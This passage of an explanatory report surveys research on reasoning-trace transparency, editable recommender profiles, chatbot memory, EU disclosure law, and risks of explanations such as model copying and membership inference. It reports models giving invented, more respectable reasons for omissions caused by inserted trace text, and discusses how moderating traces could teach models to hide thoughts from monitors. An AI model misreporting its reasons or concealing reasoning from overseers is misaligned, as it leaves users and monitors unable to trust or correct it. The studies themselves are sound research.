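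Missing steps are also common in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check reasoning from six models that can interpret images, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases, more than any other error. When asked the same question as the crowdworkers, the models also did poorly, detecting only 30% to 68% of missing steps. More specific instructions raised detection to 90% but also caused false alarms on half of the intact reasoning. A second model can therefore help a user check a trace, but it too often overlooks missing steps.

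### What people do in ordinary conversations

None of these experiments measured how often people question a chatbot without being asked to. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two collections of conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. About three-quarters of the user messages responded to something that could be checked. A language model sorted those messages into accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). One person reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels.

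Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on without doing either after the rest, although they may have looked those answers up elsewhere. In ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, the ratio of checking to challenging was 12% lower when the record included a reasoning trace, but in WildChat, a collection of contributed conversations, it was 16% higher.

Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, model and answer length, but the collections still differ in who contributed to them and what the exports preserve. A trace may also be present because the question was difficult, and difficulty would itself make people more likely to object. The reversal is therefore no reason to expect that showing traces will generally make people ask for evidence or argue back.

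Many users may not read a model's written reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of editable reasoning, 11 of the 16 participants said they rarely or never looked at the reasoning when using models that show it, although all of them used chatbots every week.

### Editing the reasoning

Pang and colleagues wanted to make traces easier to read and to let users correct them. Their prototype, Hippo, uses GPT-4o to arrange a raw trace from DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics and subtopics. Users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any part while the tree is growing. If the trace contains a remark like "Wait, what is the user's budget?", Hippo can pause and prompt the user for the answer. When the user has finished, Hippo inserts the edited text in place of the original trace, and the model writes its answer from there.

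The participants considered two dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They used Hippo for one and, for the other, a version that displayed the trace as plain text they could also edit. Their average ratings, out of 7, were:

| | Plain editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | .003 |
| Was aware of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | .012 |
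| Felt confident about the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | .049 |
| Was satisfied with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | .147 |

Both versions allowed editing, so Hippo's presentation must have created the extra sense of control. One participant said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Students had the same difficulty with a text classifier's 6,000 word weights. Even in Hippo, people rarely changed anything unless it asked them a question.

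Much of the benefit seems to have come from the questions. One participant, asked about the friend, said that the friend sometimes gaslights people, and was pleased when the answer included advice for that. He could have put this in his original request but might not have thought to. The same question from an ordinary chatbot, before its answer, might have helped as much without any visible reasoning. The questions also had a drawback, since one participant began to doubt the model because it needed to confirm so many things.

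Pang and colleagues report that Hippo lets people quickly identify and interrupt mistaken reasoning. Their evidence comes from observation and interviews, because the dilemmas had no right answers and the study didn't plant errors for people to catch. *Vis-CoT* (2025) presents a similar tool, in which users remove faulty steps and add their own premises, and claims that it raised accuracy on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions by up to 24 percentage points. The study compared people using the tool with a model working alone, so some of the gain may have come from what the users already knew.

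Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o makes these links by judging which steps support which sentences, but a step can support a sentence without having produced it. The links help users find the argument for a piece of advice, but they do not prove that removing the step would remove the advice.

### Does an edited trace change the answer?

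Users can redirect a model by editing its reasoning trace only if the trace affects the output. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by inserting sentences into the traces of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the models almost always included. The inserted text was an instruction to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

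| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item on the list, trace unchanged | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item on the list, absurd reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item on the list, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Later explanation gave the absurd reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Later explanation gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

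The edits usually worked, so the text of a trace can change the answer. But DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 44% of cases when the reason was plausible. The test also made it easier for the edits to work, because the inserted sentence was a direct order and a list of great scientists has no single right answer. In a mathematics problem, a model might correct an altered step. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or added mistakes to them, and the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

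The last two rows show why asking a chatbot to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading the trace. The models often replaced the inserted reason with a more respectable one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The percentages somewhat understate how often the models explained themselves accurately, because they include samples in which the item was still on the list and the question made no sense. If all of DeepSeek-R1's accurate explanations came from samples where the item was missing, it gave the inserted reason in 63% of those samples when that reason was plausible, but only 7% when it was absurd.

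Hao and colleagues also tried putting the instruction in the user's message. The model then attributed the omission to the user's request. When they edited the trace instead, it treated the instruction as its own decision. For someone who only wants Einstein left out, typing the request is easier and leaves a clearer record of why he is missing.

Users can edit a trace to add a consideration or remove one that the model has written down, but they can't remove an influence that the trace doesn't mention. If a user's question includes a professor's opinion and the model follows it without saying so in the trace, the user has nothing to delete. They would have to suspect that the opinion influenced the answer, take it out of the question and ask again.

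## What happens when people can see and edit the profile a service has learned?

A chatbot writes a new reasoning trace for each answer, but many services also keep a profile of each user and use it whenever they choose what to show. One wrong entry can spoil recommendations for months, and correcting it once could fix all of them. Whether users can correct it depends on how the service stores what it has learned.

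Many recommenders store a vector, which is a list of learned numbers. In matrix factorization, a standard method, every user and every item has one, and

predicted rating = overall average + user offset + item offset + u · v

The user offset is high for people who rate everything generously, and the item offset is high for items that most people like. The last term multiplies each of the user's numbers (u) by the item's matching number (v) and adds the results. Suppose a parent's vector is (0.9, −0.4) and a nursery rhyme's is (1.0, 0.5). The last term is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the recommender predicts that this parent will rate the song 0.7 points higher than the averages and offsets alone would give.

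The parent wants to lower that figure but can't tell which number to change. Training only makes the predictions fit people's ratings, and many sets of numbers fit equally well. For example, rotating all the user and item vectors in the same way changes the numbers but not the predictions. The first number in a vector therefore has no fixed meaning, such as "children's music", that a service could label it with.

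A list of topics is easier to correct, because the parent can find "nursery rhymes" and delete it. A written profile can also express conditions, such as "children's songs, but only in the car", but the service then needs a language model to interpret them. Neither helps the parent if the service shows a readable profile but still bases its recommendations on a vector.

### Scrutable user models

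Researchers were designing profiles that people could inspect long before language models could write them. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, calls such profiles scrutable and gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper selects stories based on a model of her interests. If the newspaper shows her a story about a Flipper film, she should be able to find the recorded preference behind that choice and the evidence for it, such as her high ratings for other films about animals. Kay's main reason for making profiles scrutable is that people should feel in control. Readers who know a page has been adapted to them naturally wonder what other people see and whether they are missing something.

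Personis, a framework for building scrutable profiles, stores evidence about a user and interprets it only when an application requests information. The same evidence can lead to different conclusions in different applications.

Tutor, an early teaching system built at the University of Sydney, let students inspect their profiles, but few did. It added or removed passages according to their answers to questions about their goals and interests. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for the first version. Of these, 29% explored how it had adapted the material, and 27% of that group, about nine students, checked what it had included and left out.

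In the third version, each adapted page had a link to an explanation that showed added passages in green and omitted ones in red. Five people tried it in the role of an invented student. All of them understood that their answers controlled the material, but three needed help to find the link. One could not work out how to return to the questions, and another did not expect to be able to influence the system, although a message above the questions said users could. The profile was about as simple as possible, since it contained only the students' own answers.

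In 2011, MovieLens took a different approach and let people react to a film without seeing their profile. The site's researchers used machine learning to estimate how strongly each of a common set of tags, such as "violent" or "cerebral", applied to each film. A user looking at one film could ask for something similar but less violent, and the site would search similar films for those with a weaker link to that tag. The researchers ran a seven-week trial with 2,531 users. Among study participants, 89% liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it permanently. These requests are easy to make because the film gives the user a reference point, but they lead the user to another film without correcting the site's profile of the user's taste.

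### How a service can write and use a text profile

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a user's profile vector with a text short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. The service would summarise the person's ratings or past activity, then recommend items using only that summary. Edits would therefore affect the recommendations, because the recommender would have no other record of the person.

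*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for films and hotels. A language model summarises a person's preferences from their reviews. A second model, trained on past ratings, uses the summary and an item's title to predict how the person would rate that item. To produce recommendations, the system predicts a rating for each candidate and sorts the candidates by predicted rating.

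The summary misses preferences that people rarely mention in reviews. Most of the profiles also contained only likes, because the average rating in both datasets was 4 out of 5. A longer profile can hold more detail but takes longer to check. The system is also much slower than multiplying two vectors.

Even so, text profiles can predict ratings nearly as well as vectors. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the system and compared it with matrix factorization, which uses vectors. The root mean squared error, an average error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.952 stars for text profiles and 0.925 for vectors on Amazon's film and television reviews. On TripAdvisor's hotel reviews, it was 0.809 for text profiles and 0.786 for vectors. *SteerEval* (2026) notes that most earlier studies found text profiles about as accurate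 as existing systems, and sometimes better.

### Does editing the text change the recommendations?

Mamie and van den Bergh also tested the effect of editing the profile. They rewrote a profile of a romantic comedy fan to describe a fan of crime and mystery thrillers. The model then predicted ratings for 110 items from each of three genres.

| Genre | Average predicted rating before the edit | Change after the edit | Average change in position, out of 330 |
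|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.10 | +0.06 | None |
| Action | 4.01 | +0.07 | Down 3.9 places |
| Crime | 4.00 | +0.09 | Up 3.9 places |

The edit raised all the predicted ratings by similar amounts, and the differences between genres were not significant. Although the profile now described a fan of crime thrillers, the model still predicted higher ratings for romances on average. The number of crime titles in the top 50 rose from 14 to 15 (28% to 30%).

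The profile accounted for about half of the variation in the model's predicted ratings. But the model used it mostly as matrix factorization uses the user offset, to estimate how generously the person rates things in general. Only 16% of the variation depended on the combination of a particular profile with a particular item, and an edit can change the order of the items only through that combination.

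The researchers then bypassed the text and steered the model's activations directly from romance towards crime. A probe's estimate that the user preferred crime rose from 6% to 100%, but the average position of crime items moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. A dashboard based on that probe would have shown the correction as successful.

The edits may have failed because the text profiles barely beat chance on a harder test of accuracy. For each of 200 users, several recommenders ranked one item the person had liked among 99 they had never interacted with. Random guessing would place the liked item ahead of 50% of the others on average. The text profiles placed it ahead of 54% when the model was given titles and 51% when it was also given descriptions. Ranking items by popularity reached 70%, and a version of matrix factorization trained to rank items rather than predict ratings reached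 81%.

Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the poor result to how the model was trained rather than to its use of text. The model learned only from items that people had chosen and reviewed, so it could learn how much they enjoyed what they chose but not what they would choose. Ordinary matrix factorization, which also learns to predict ratings, did almost as badly at 55%, which supports this explanation. However, the comparison did not include a text profile trained for ranking, and the edits all started from one invented profile, so other text-based recommenders may respond better.

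Checking that an edit changes the text correctly is a much easier test. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) used two language models to check edits that added or removed a colour or a type of clothing in the profiles of customers of the clothing retailer H&M. The models rated at least 98% of the edits as leaving the customer's other preferences intact. Even a correct edit could leave the recommended clothes unchanged, just as the crime edit barely changed the recommended films.

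### Previewing the effect of a click

If a service showed people the effect of each edit, they would find out sooner when an edit does nothing. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (2020). They used "like" buttons, which also change a profile, though users never see that profile. Participants imagined they were at an airport with five minutes to collect articles to read on a flight. They browsed a collection of 684 articles from Lifehacker, a site with tips on productivity and everyday life, while a panel beside the articles recommended four. The program represented each article by 50 numbers and filled the panel with the articles closest to those the person had liked.

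The researchers tested seven versions of the panel, using four different timings for its changes. The panel showed a preview of the new recommendations when a person rested the mouse on a like button before clicking, changed immediately after a click, changed after every third like, or never changed. Each of the first three timings came in two forms, one of which marked new articles in yellow and greyed out those about to disappear. Eleven employees of a large technology company tried several versions in a laboratory, and the researchers also analysed data from 567 people online, each of whom used one version.

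In the laboratory, eight of the 11 participants preferred the preview, and nine liked the delayed version least. Several said the preview let them find out what a like would do without committing themselves. One said they were normally reluctant to like a hip-hop song in case the service concluded they were a hip-hop fan. Nine of the 11 preferred to have changes marked, although some found it stressful to watch articles get crossed out before they had read them.

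The online participants clicked "like" most often when the panel was slow to respond. They averaged 7.5 and 8.5 likes in the two delayed versions, compared with about 4.8 when the panel changed immediately or never. (The paper describes the larger increase as 98%, but these averages make it 77%.) Comments from the laboratory suggest that people kept clicking to make something happen. One person said, "I was trying to get my recommendations to change". A recommender that treats those clicks as evidence of taste will misjudge what the user likes. A listener who sends Spotify a note and sees no change for several hours has the same reason to send another.

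People who had the preview were less likely to click a like button after resting the mouse on it for at least a second. Schnabel and colleagues interpret this as greater selectivity, which could give the recommender better data. But people with the preview also rested the mouse on the button just to see the preview, so more of these pauses would end without a click even if people were no choosier about what they liked. The number of likes did not differ significantly between the preview and immediate versions. People with the preview were more likely to open, save or examine a recommendation just after the panel changed, which is better evidence that they chose changes they wanted. The study did not test whether they ended up with better reading lists.

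Schnabel and colleagues cite research by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with what a service showed them when they had controls, whether or not the controls did anything. Higher satisfaction alone therefore doesn't show that the controls work.

### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

Instagram is the largest service for which the effect of profile edits is public. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page called "Your Algorithm" for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the United States that December. By June 2026, the page covered Reels, the main feed and the Explore tab worldwide, in English. It summarizes the topics that Instagram has inferred a person is interested in. People can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind the recommendation.

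*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, which owns Instagram, built the system behind this page. A language model reads a selection of someone's recent activity and proposes interests. The system then searches the person's history for events that support each interest and discards any interest without enough of them. In tests, requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of listed interests that matched a reference profile from 70% to 77%, but lowered the share of the reference profile's interests that the list included from 46% to 29%.

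Meta asked 393 people to rate 7,261 of the interests on their pages, and they judged about 88.5% accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one (41%) was that they had watched such content without being interested in it, like the parent with the nursery rhymes. More evidence from the viewing history would not reveal this mistake. Another 29% of rejected interests had been temporary.

The page shows only the highest-ranked interests on the list, and the list is an addition to a recommender that still uses vectors and other representations nobody can read. Some interests never reach the list because they fail Meta's checks for sensitive content. The main recommender might still respond to the viewing that suggested them, so a topic missing from the page may still influence recommendations.

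Unlike the film recommender, Instagram has special mechanisms to make edits work. It stores what people ask for separately from what it infers, so later viewing cannot silently undo a correction. When someone adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top places for them. It also tracks how many painting videos the person has seen recently, to avoid showing too many on one topic.

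On the day people added new interests, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6% of them, though one video is a low standard for someone who watches hundreds a day. In a randomised experiment, switching off all three features that promote matching videos reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. If the same reduction applies to the 79.6%, about 46% of new interests would have had a matching video without these features, although the experiment used a slightly narrower definition. Finding extra videos accounted for 13.7 points, reserving places for 11.1 and raising scores for 8.7, but these shares depend on the order in which the researchers switched the features off.

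The evidence is weaker for removing a topic, which is what the parent wants. Meta's existing filter blocked some content related to unwanted interests. An improved version, which also lowers the ranking of similar videos, reduced the share of unwanted interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and 24.0% after four weeks. Guo and colleagues do not report how often these interests reappeared under the old filter. If half came back within four weeks under that filter, 38% would still come back under the new one.

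People had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. In non-randomised comparisons, they liked 11.55% of videos that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and watched them for 10% less time. The interests may have been too broad to pick out good videos, or people may have asked for things they thought they ought to watch.

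All of these figures come from Meta. Neither Instagram's announcement nor the paper gives the number of people who open or edit the page, so the control could work for most people who use it and still affect very few Instagram users.

### What assistants remember

Chatbots can keep profiles of their users too, usually as text. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. ChatGPT saves short notes, such as the fact that the user has a toddler, and uses them in later conversations. Users can read the notes, delete them or turn the feature off. Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes saved from it, so someone who wants ChatGPT to forget something may have to delete both.

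In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on users' past conversations as well as its saved notes. Users could turn this off, but what ChatGPT took from those conversations did not appear as separate entries in the list of notes, so the list looked the same but was less complete than before. Later that year, Anthropic introduced a written summary of what Claude remembers, which users can read and edit.

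Correcting a memory changes the text that the assistant receives, but not what it infers about the user from the conversation itself, as TalkTuner's dashboard showed. A list of memories also doesn't show which of them influenced a given answer. OpenAI's announcements of the two features described the controls but gave no figures for how many people use them or how much answers change after a deletion. Users can roughly check memory's effect by comparing answers with it on and off.

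### What European law requires

Kay cited a 1995 European data protection directive that entitled people to an intelligible account of the data a system held about them. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters their recommenders use. They must include the most important criteria for deciding what a person sees and the reasons for their relative importance. Small companies are generally exempt.

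Platforms also have to describe any options for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the service where the recommendations appear. Article 27 does not require platforms to create such options. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

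Article 27 calls for a global explanation of the system. A parent could learn from it that viewing time counts more than likes, but not that the service has concluded that the parent enjoys nursery rhymes. Switching to a feed without profiling would remove that conclusion along with everything the service had learned correctly. Some other controls involve a similar trade-off. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook tab for friends' updates and custom Threads feeds that people build from topics or accounts they choose. Article 27 itself does not require platforms to publish how many people use their options or how much the recommendations change when they do.

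## What does disclosure cost developers and other people?

Article 27 requires platforms to give only a general account of how their recommenders work. A more detailed account might help the parent with the nursery rhymes, but a competitor could use it to build a similar recommender, and a record label could use it to push its songs up the ranking. Some explanations also reveal information about people in the training data, who may never have used the service.

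### Copying a model from its explanations

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a linear model that has no constant term:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A lender using a linear model multiplies each of d facts about an applicant, such as salary and age, by a secret weight and adds the results to get a score. A common way to explain a score is to give its gradient, which is how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. A rival who sees only scores needs d applications with linearly independent inputs and then has to solve d equations. If the model uses 50 facts, the rival needs 50 applications instead of one. Showing each weight multiplied by the applicant's own value does little to hide the weights, because rivals know the values they entered and can divide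 by them.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this result to a small neural network:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each of the network's h hidden units multiplies the inputs by a list of weights, Aᵢ, and adds up the results. The unit passes on the total if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The network then multiplies the unit's output by another weight, wᵢ. While no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model, so its gradient stays the same. When unit i switches, the gradient changes by wᵢAᵢ. The copying method searches along a line of inputs to narrow down where the gradient changes, then subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. This gives wᵢAᵢ, except for its sign. After doing this for every unit, the method works out the signs from the network's outputs.

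The number of gradient queries needed to copy a network grows roughly as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. Each query returns one number if it reveals only the output, and 785 if it also reveals the gradient. A rival therefore needs at least 100 queries with gradients, but tens of thousands without them. The proof assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it doesn't apply to networks with more hidden units than inputs.

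For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. A copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 using outputs alone. Gradients helped less with more complex networks. They reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two networks that classify small photographs. Gradients made very little difference when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

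These experiments assume a service that returns exact gradients for any input. An explanation such as "your salary counted against you" gives an applicant or a rival far less information. A rival with enough queries can copy a model from its outputs even without explanations, so the harm to the developer is that explanations make copying easier.

### Reasoning traces as training material

A rival can copy a language model using the text of its reasoning traces, without access to its gradients. The rival sends the model many questions, saves the traces and answers, and trains its own model to predict each token in them from the ones before it. Developers call this distillation. Suppose a question asks for a 15% deposit on a $240 hotel bill. The answer "$36" gives the rival's model almost nothing to learn from, but a trace that shows how to find 10% of the bill, halve it to get 5%, and add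 the two gives it a method. On harder problems, a trace may run to thousands of tokens, and the rival's model can learn from each one. The rival can also discard traces that end in wrong answers, if it has a way to check them. The resulting model imitates the original's reasoning but has different weights.

A summary gives a rival less to imitate because it leaves out most of the steps. Competition was one reason OpenAI gave in 2024 for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company as saying it weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI also did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought", meaning reasoning it had not trained to follow its rules for what the model may tell people. For example, a model deciding whether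 to answer a question about poisons might write out dangerous details before refusing.

### Would traces become less honest if users could read them?

Apart from concerns about competitors, a developer may hide traces because disclosure could make them less useful for monitoring the model. Suppose users complain that a travel assistant's trace described them as short of money. The developer could train the model not to write such remarks, but the model might still choose cheaper hotels for those users, and the developer would have lost a way to find out why. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, OpenAI worried that disclosure would create an incentive to moderate the reasoning during training, which could teach the model to keep "bad thoughts" out of the text. OpenAI chose to leave the raw trace unmoderated, keep it private and show users a summary.

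The argument is plausible, but it depends on how the developer responds to complaints. A company could publish raw traces, still refuse to train on them, and accept some embarrassment. Hiding the traces doesn't guarantee that they stay informative, since the developer may have other reasons to clean them up. Because the policy also protects OpenAI from distillation, outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

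### What developers show now

OpenAI has since begun showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning. The change came shortly after DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning visible (*OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*, 2025). Until then, users of o3-mini, o1 and o1-mini had seen only reasoning summaries, which were sometimes wrong.

In 2026, what users see depends mainly on whether the developer has released the model's weights. *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's blog post from that year, describes traces as usually hidden in closed models and visible in open-weight ones. Palod and colleagues' observations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fit this pattern. Developers of open-weight models can do little to hide traces, because anyone who runs such a model can read everything it writes.

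| What users see | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | DeepSeek-R1 | Anyone can study the reasoning or train on it |
| Summary | o1 in ChatGPT at its release | Users depend on the summary being accurate |
| Nothing | o1 at its release, for developers building on it | Customers pay for text they cannot inspect |

Hiding a trace does not fully protect it. *What Is Reasoning* responded to a 2026 paper showing how to extract reasoning from closed models, and to online discussions about tricking models into leaking it. The post also gives a reason unrelated to secrecy for separating traces from answers, which is that traces can be long and confusing.

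Many of the objections come from programmers who build products on these models. One of them, Willison, was unhappy with OpenAI's decision because his work depends on interpreting what a model does. If a program built on o1 gives a customer a wrong answer, its developer may not be able to tell whether the model misunderstood the instructions or made a mistake later on. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* adds that these developers paid for every token of o1's reasoning without receiving even the summary. A short answer could therefore cost them a lot, and they could not check whether the model had used the tokens for anything useful.

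With OpenAI's older programming interface, a developer's program sends the conversation back to the model at each turn. Because OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning traces secret, the program cannot include them, and reasoning models perform worse. OpenAI's newer interface gets around this, but the company promoted it as faster, easier and more flexible. Goedecke accepts that OpenAI may keep the traces secret but thinks it should have said openly that the new interface was a workaround for a problem caused by hiding them.

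Providing only summaries of reasoning traces also limits outside researchers, who cannot tell whether an omission comes from the trace or the summary. They therefore cannot properly repeat the tests that Young and Hao and colleagues ran on open models. The companies can run such tests themselves, but then the public has to rely on their account of the results.

### Explanations that expose people in the training data

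Copying a model mostly harms its developer. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) examined a risk to the people whose records the developer used for training, in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour has diabetes.

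Gradient explanations can give this away because of how training works. Training makes a model more certain about the examples it learns from, so small changes to those examples barely affect its output. Their gradients therefore tend to be small and even. The attacker calculates how much the numbers in an explanation vary,

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − μ)²

where φᵢ is the number for input i and μ is the average of those numbers. If the result is below some threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Suppose the explanation for one patient is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and for another is (0.9, −0.6, 0.3). The results are 0.02 and 1.14, so with a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would guess that the hospital had trained on the first patient but not the second. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a similar model on similar data.

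Shokri and colleagues tried this on models trained on six datasets. Half of the records they tested had been in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
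| Photographs, 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked only on models that were much more accurate on their training records than on new ones, a sign of overfitting. It failed on the photographs, even though those models had overfitted, because gradients vary so much between images. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by preventing overfitting, which also makes the model more accurate on new cases.

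Withholding explanations may do little to stop an attacker if the service already shows its confidence in every possible answer. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker could use those probabilities almost as successfully as the model's actual errors, and that combining the probabilities with explanations worked no better than using the stronger of the two alone. Gradient explanations help an attacker most when the service otherwise shows only its chosen answer.

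Explaining a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it is much riskier. The method that Shokri and colleagues tested looks for the records whose removal from training would change the prediction most. A record in the training data often has a strong influence on its own prediction, so someone who enters it may get it back as part of the explanation, which confirms that it was in the training data. When the system showed the five most influential records, they included the record entered for 63% of the diabetic patients in the training data, 21% of the people in the census data, and 24% of the images in a dataset of dogs and fish.

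Unusual records were often easier to expose. Birds made up 0.6% of the dogs-and-fish images, mostly because some pictures showed them eating fish, and 84% of them appeared in their own explanations. So did all the children under ten in the diabetes data, although each training set of 2,000 patients would have contained only about four. The pattern did not hold for every group in the census data, where 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people appeared in their own explanations but 16% of Black people did, which was below the overall average.

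An attacker can recover training records without already having them. Shokri and colleagues could recover almost an entire training set when the data had many features. They asked about made-up cases, choosing each new one so that the records already found had no influence on it. A lender that shows a loan applicant five similar past applicants might help the applicant, but it could also be disclosing real people's finances.

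Some explanations seem to protect the training data. LIME, which changes an input many times and fits a simple model to the results, did not help the attacker do better than chance. Neither did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an input. But Shokri and colleagues suspect that these methods leak less because they test the model on unrealistic inputs, where its behaviour is a poor guide to how it treats real ones. If so, they protect privacy by explaining the model less accurately. SmoothGrad also did not protect the model itself. Milli and colleagues could copy networks from smoothed gradients about as quickly as from raw ones, so a lender that chose SmoothGrad to protect its customers' data could still have its model copied by competitors.

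*DeepLeak* (2026) describes other kinds of leak, in which attackers use explanations to infer a person's race or gender, or to reconstruct their face. It also describes defences based on differential privacy, which adds random noise during a calculation to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. With too much noise, though, an explanation may no longer give the real reasons for a decision.

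### What happens when people adapt to the rule?

Explanations that work as intended can still make a system less accurate. Phone-based lenders, for example, often judge applicants by how they use their phones. If a lender discloses that people who make more calls get larger loans, some borrowers will make more calls without becoming more likely to repay. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured this effect in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender.

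The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded the phone use of 1,557 people and paid them according to what it predicted about them. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a high income. In other weeks, they were paid if it predicted that they were intelligent or active. The researchers told some participants only what the app was predicting. They also showed others the rule it used, with a calculator for working out what they would earn by changing their behaviour.

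The ordinary rule for income, chosen to fit people's usual phone use, added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Making 20 more calls and sending 30 fewer texts would earn a participant about 24 cents more. On average, people who knew only the goal made about seven fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. People who saw the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, as one would expect, but none of these changes in either group was clearly distinguishable from chance.

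Björkegren and colleagues also designed a rule that allowed for such changes in advance. In earlier weeks, they had paid people for specific actions to find out how easily they could change them. An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only half a person more. For a single behaviour, the researchers' model is

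behaviour under the rule = usual behaviour + b / c

where b is the payment for each action and c measures how quickly the effort of changing the behaviour grows. They estimated c at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls. The ordinary rule should therefore lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035) but make only one more call (0.625 / 0.591).

An ordinary learning method sets payments to fit people's usual behaviour, while the new method sets them to fit how people will behave after they have responded. The new method kept the payment for calls fairly high, at 0.542 cents, but cut the penalty for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, so people should change the number they send by three instead of 11. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which people found harder to change.

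The researchers measured accuracy by the root mean squared error of the payments, in dollars:

| Rule | Income: hidden | Income: disclosed | All goals: hidden | All goals: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Designed for adaptation | 3.23 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Across all goals, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by at most about 8%, because a developer who has to disclose can switch to the new rule, whose error when disclosed (4.31) is 8% above the ordinary rule's when hidden (4.00). They call this an upper limit because people may eventually work out a hidden rule too. But the new rule was more accurate than the ordinary one even when both were hidden. Compared with the best hidden rule in the experiment, disclosure raised error by 13%.

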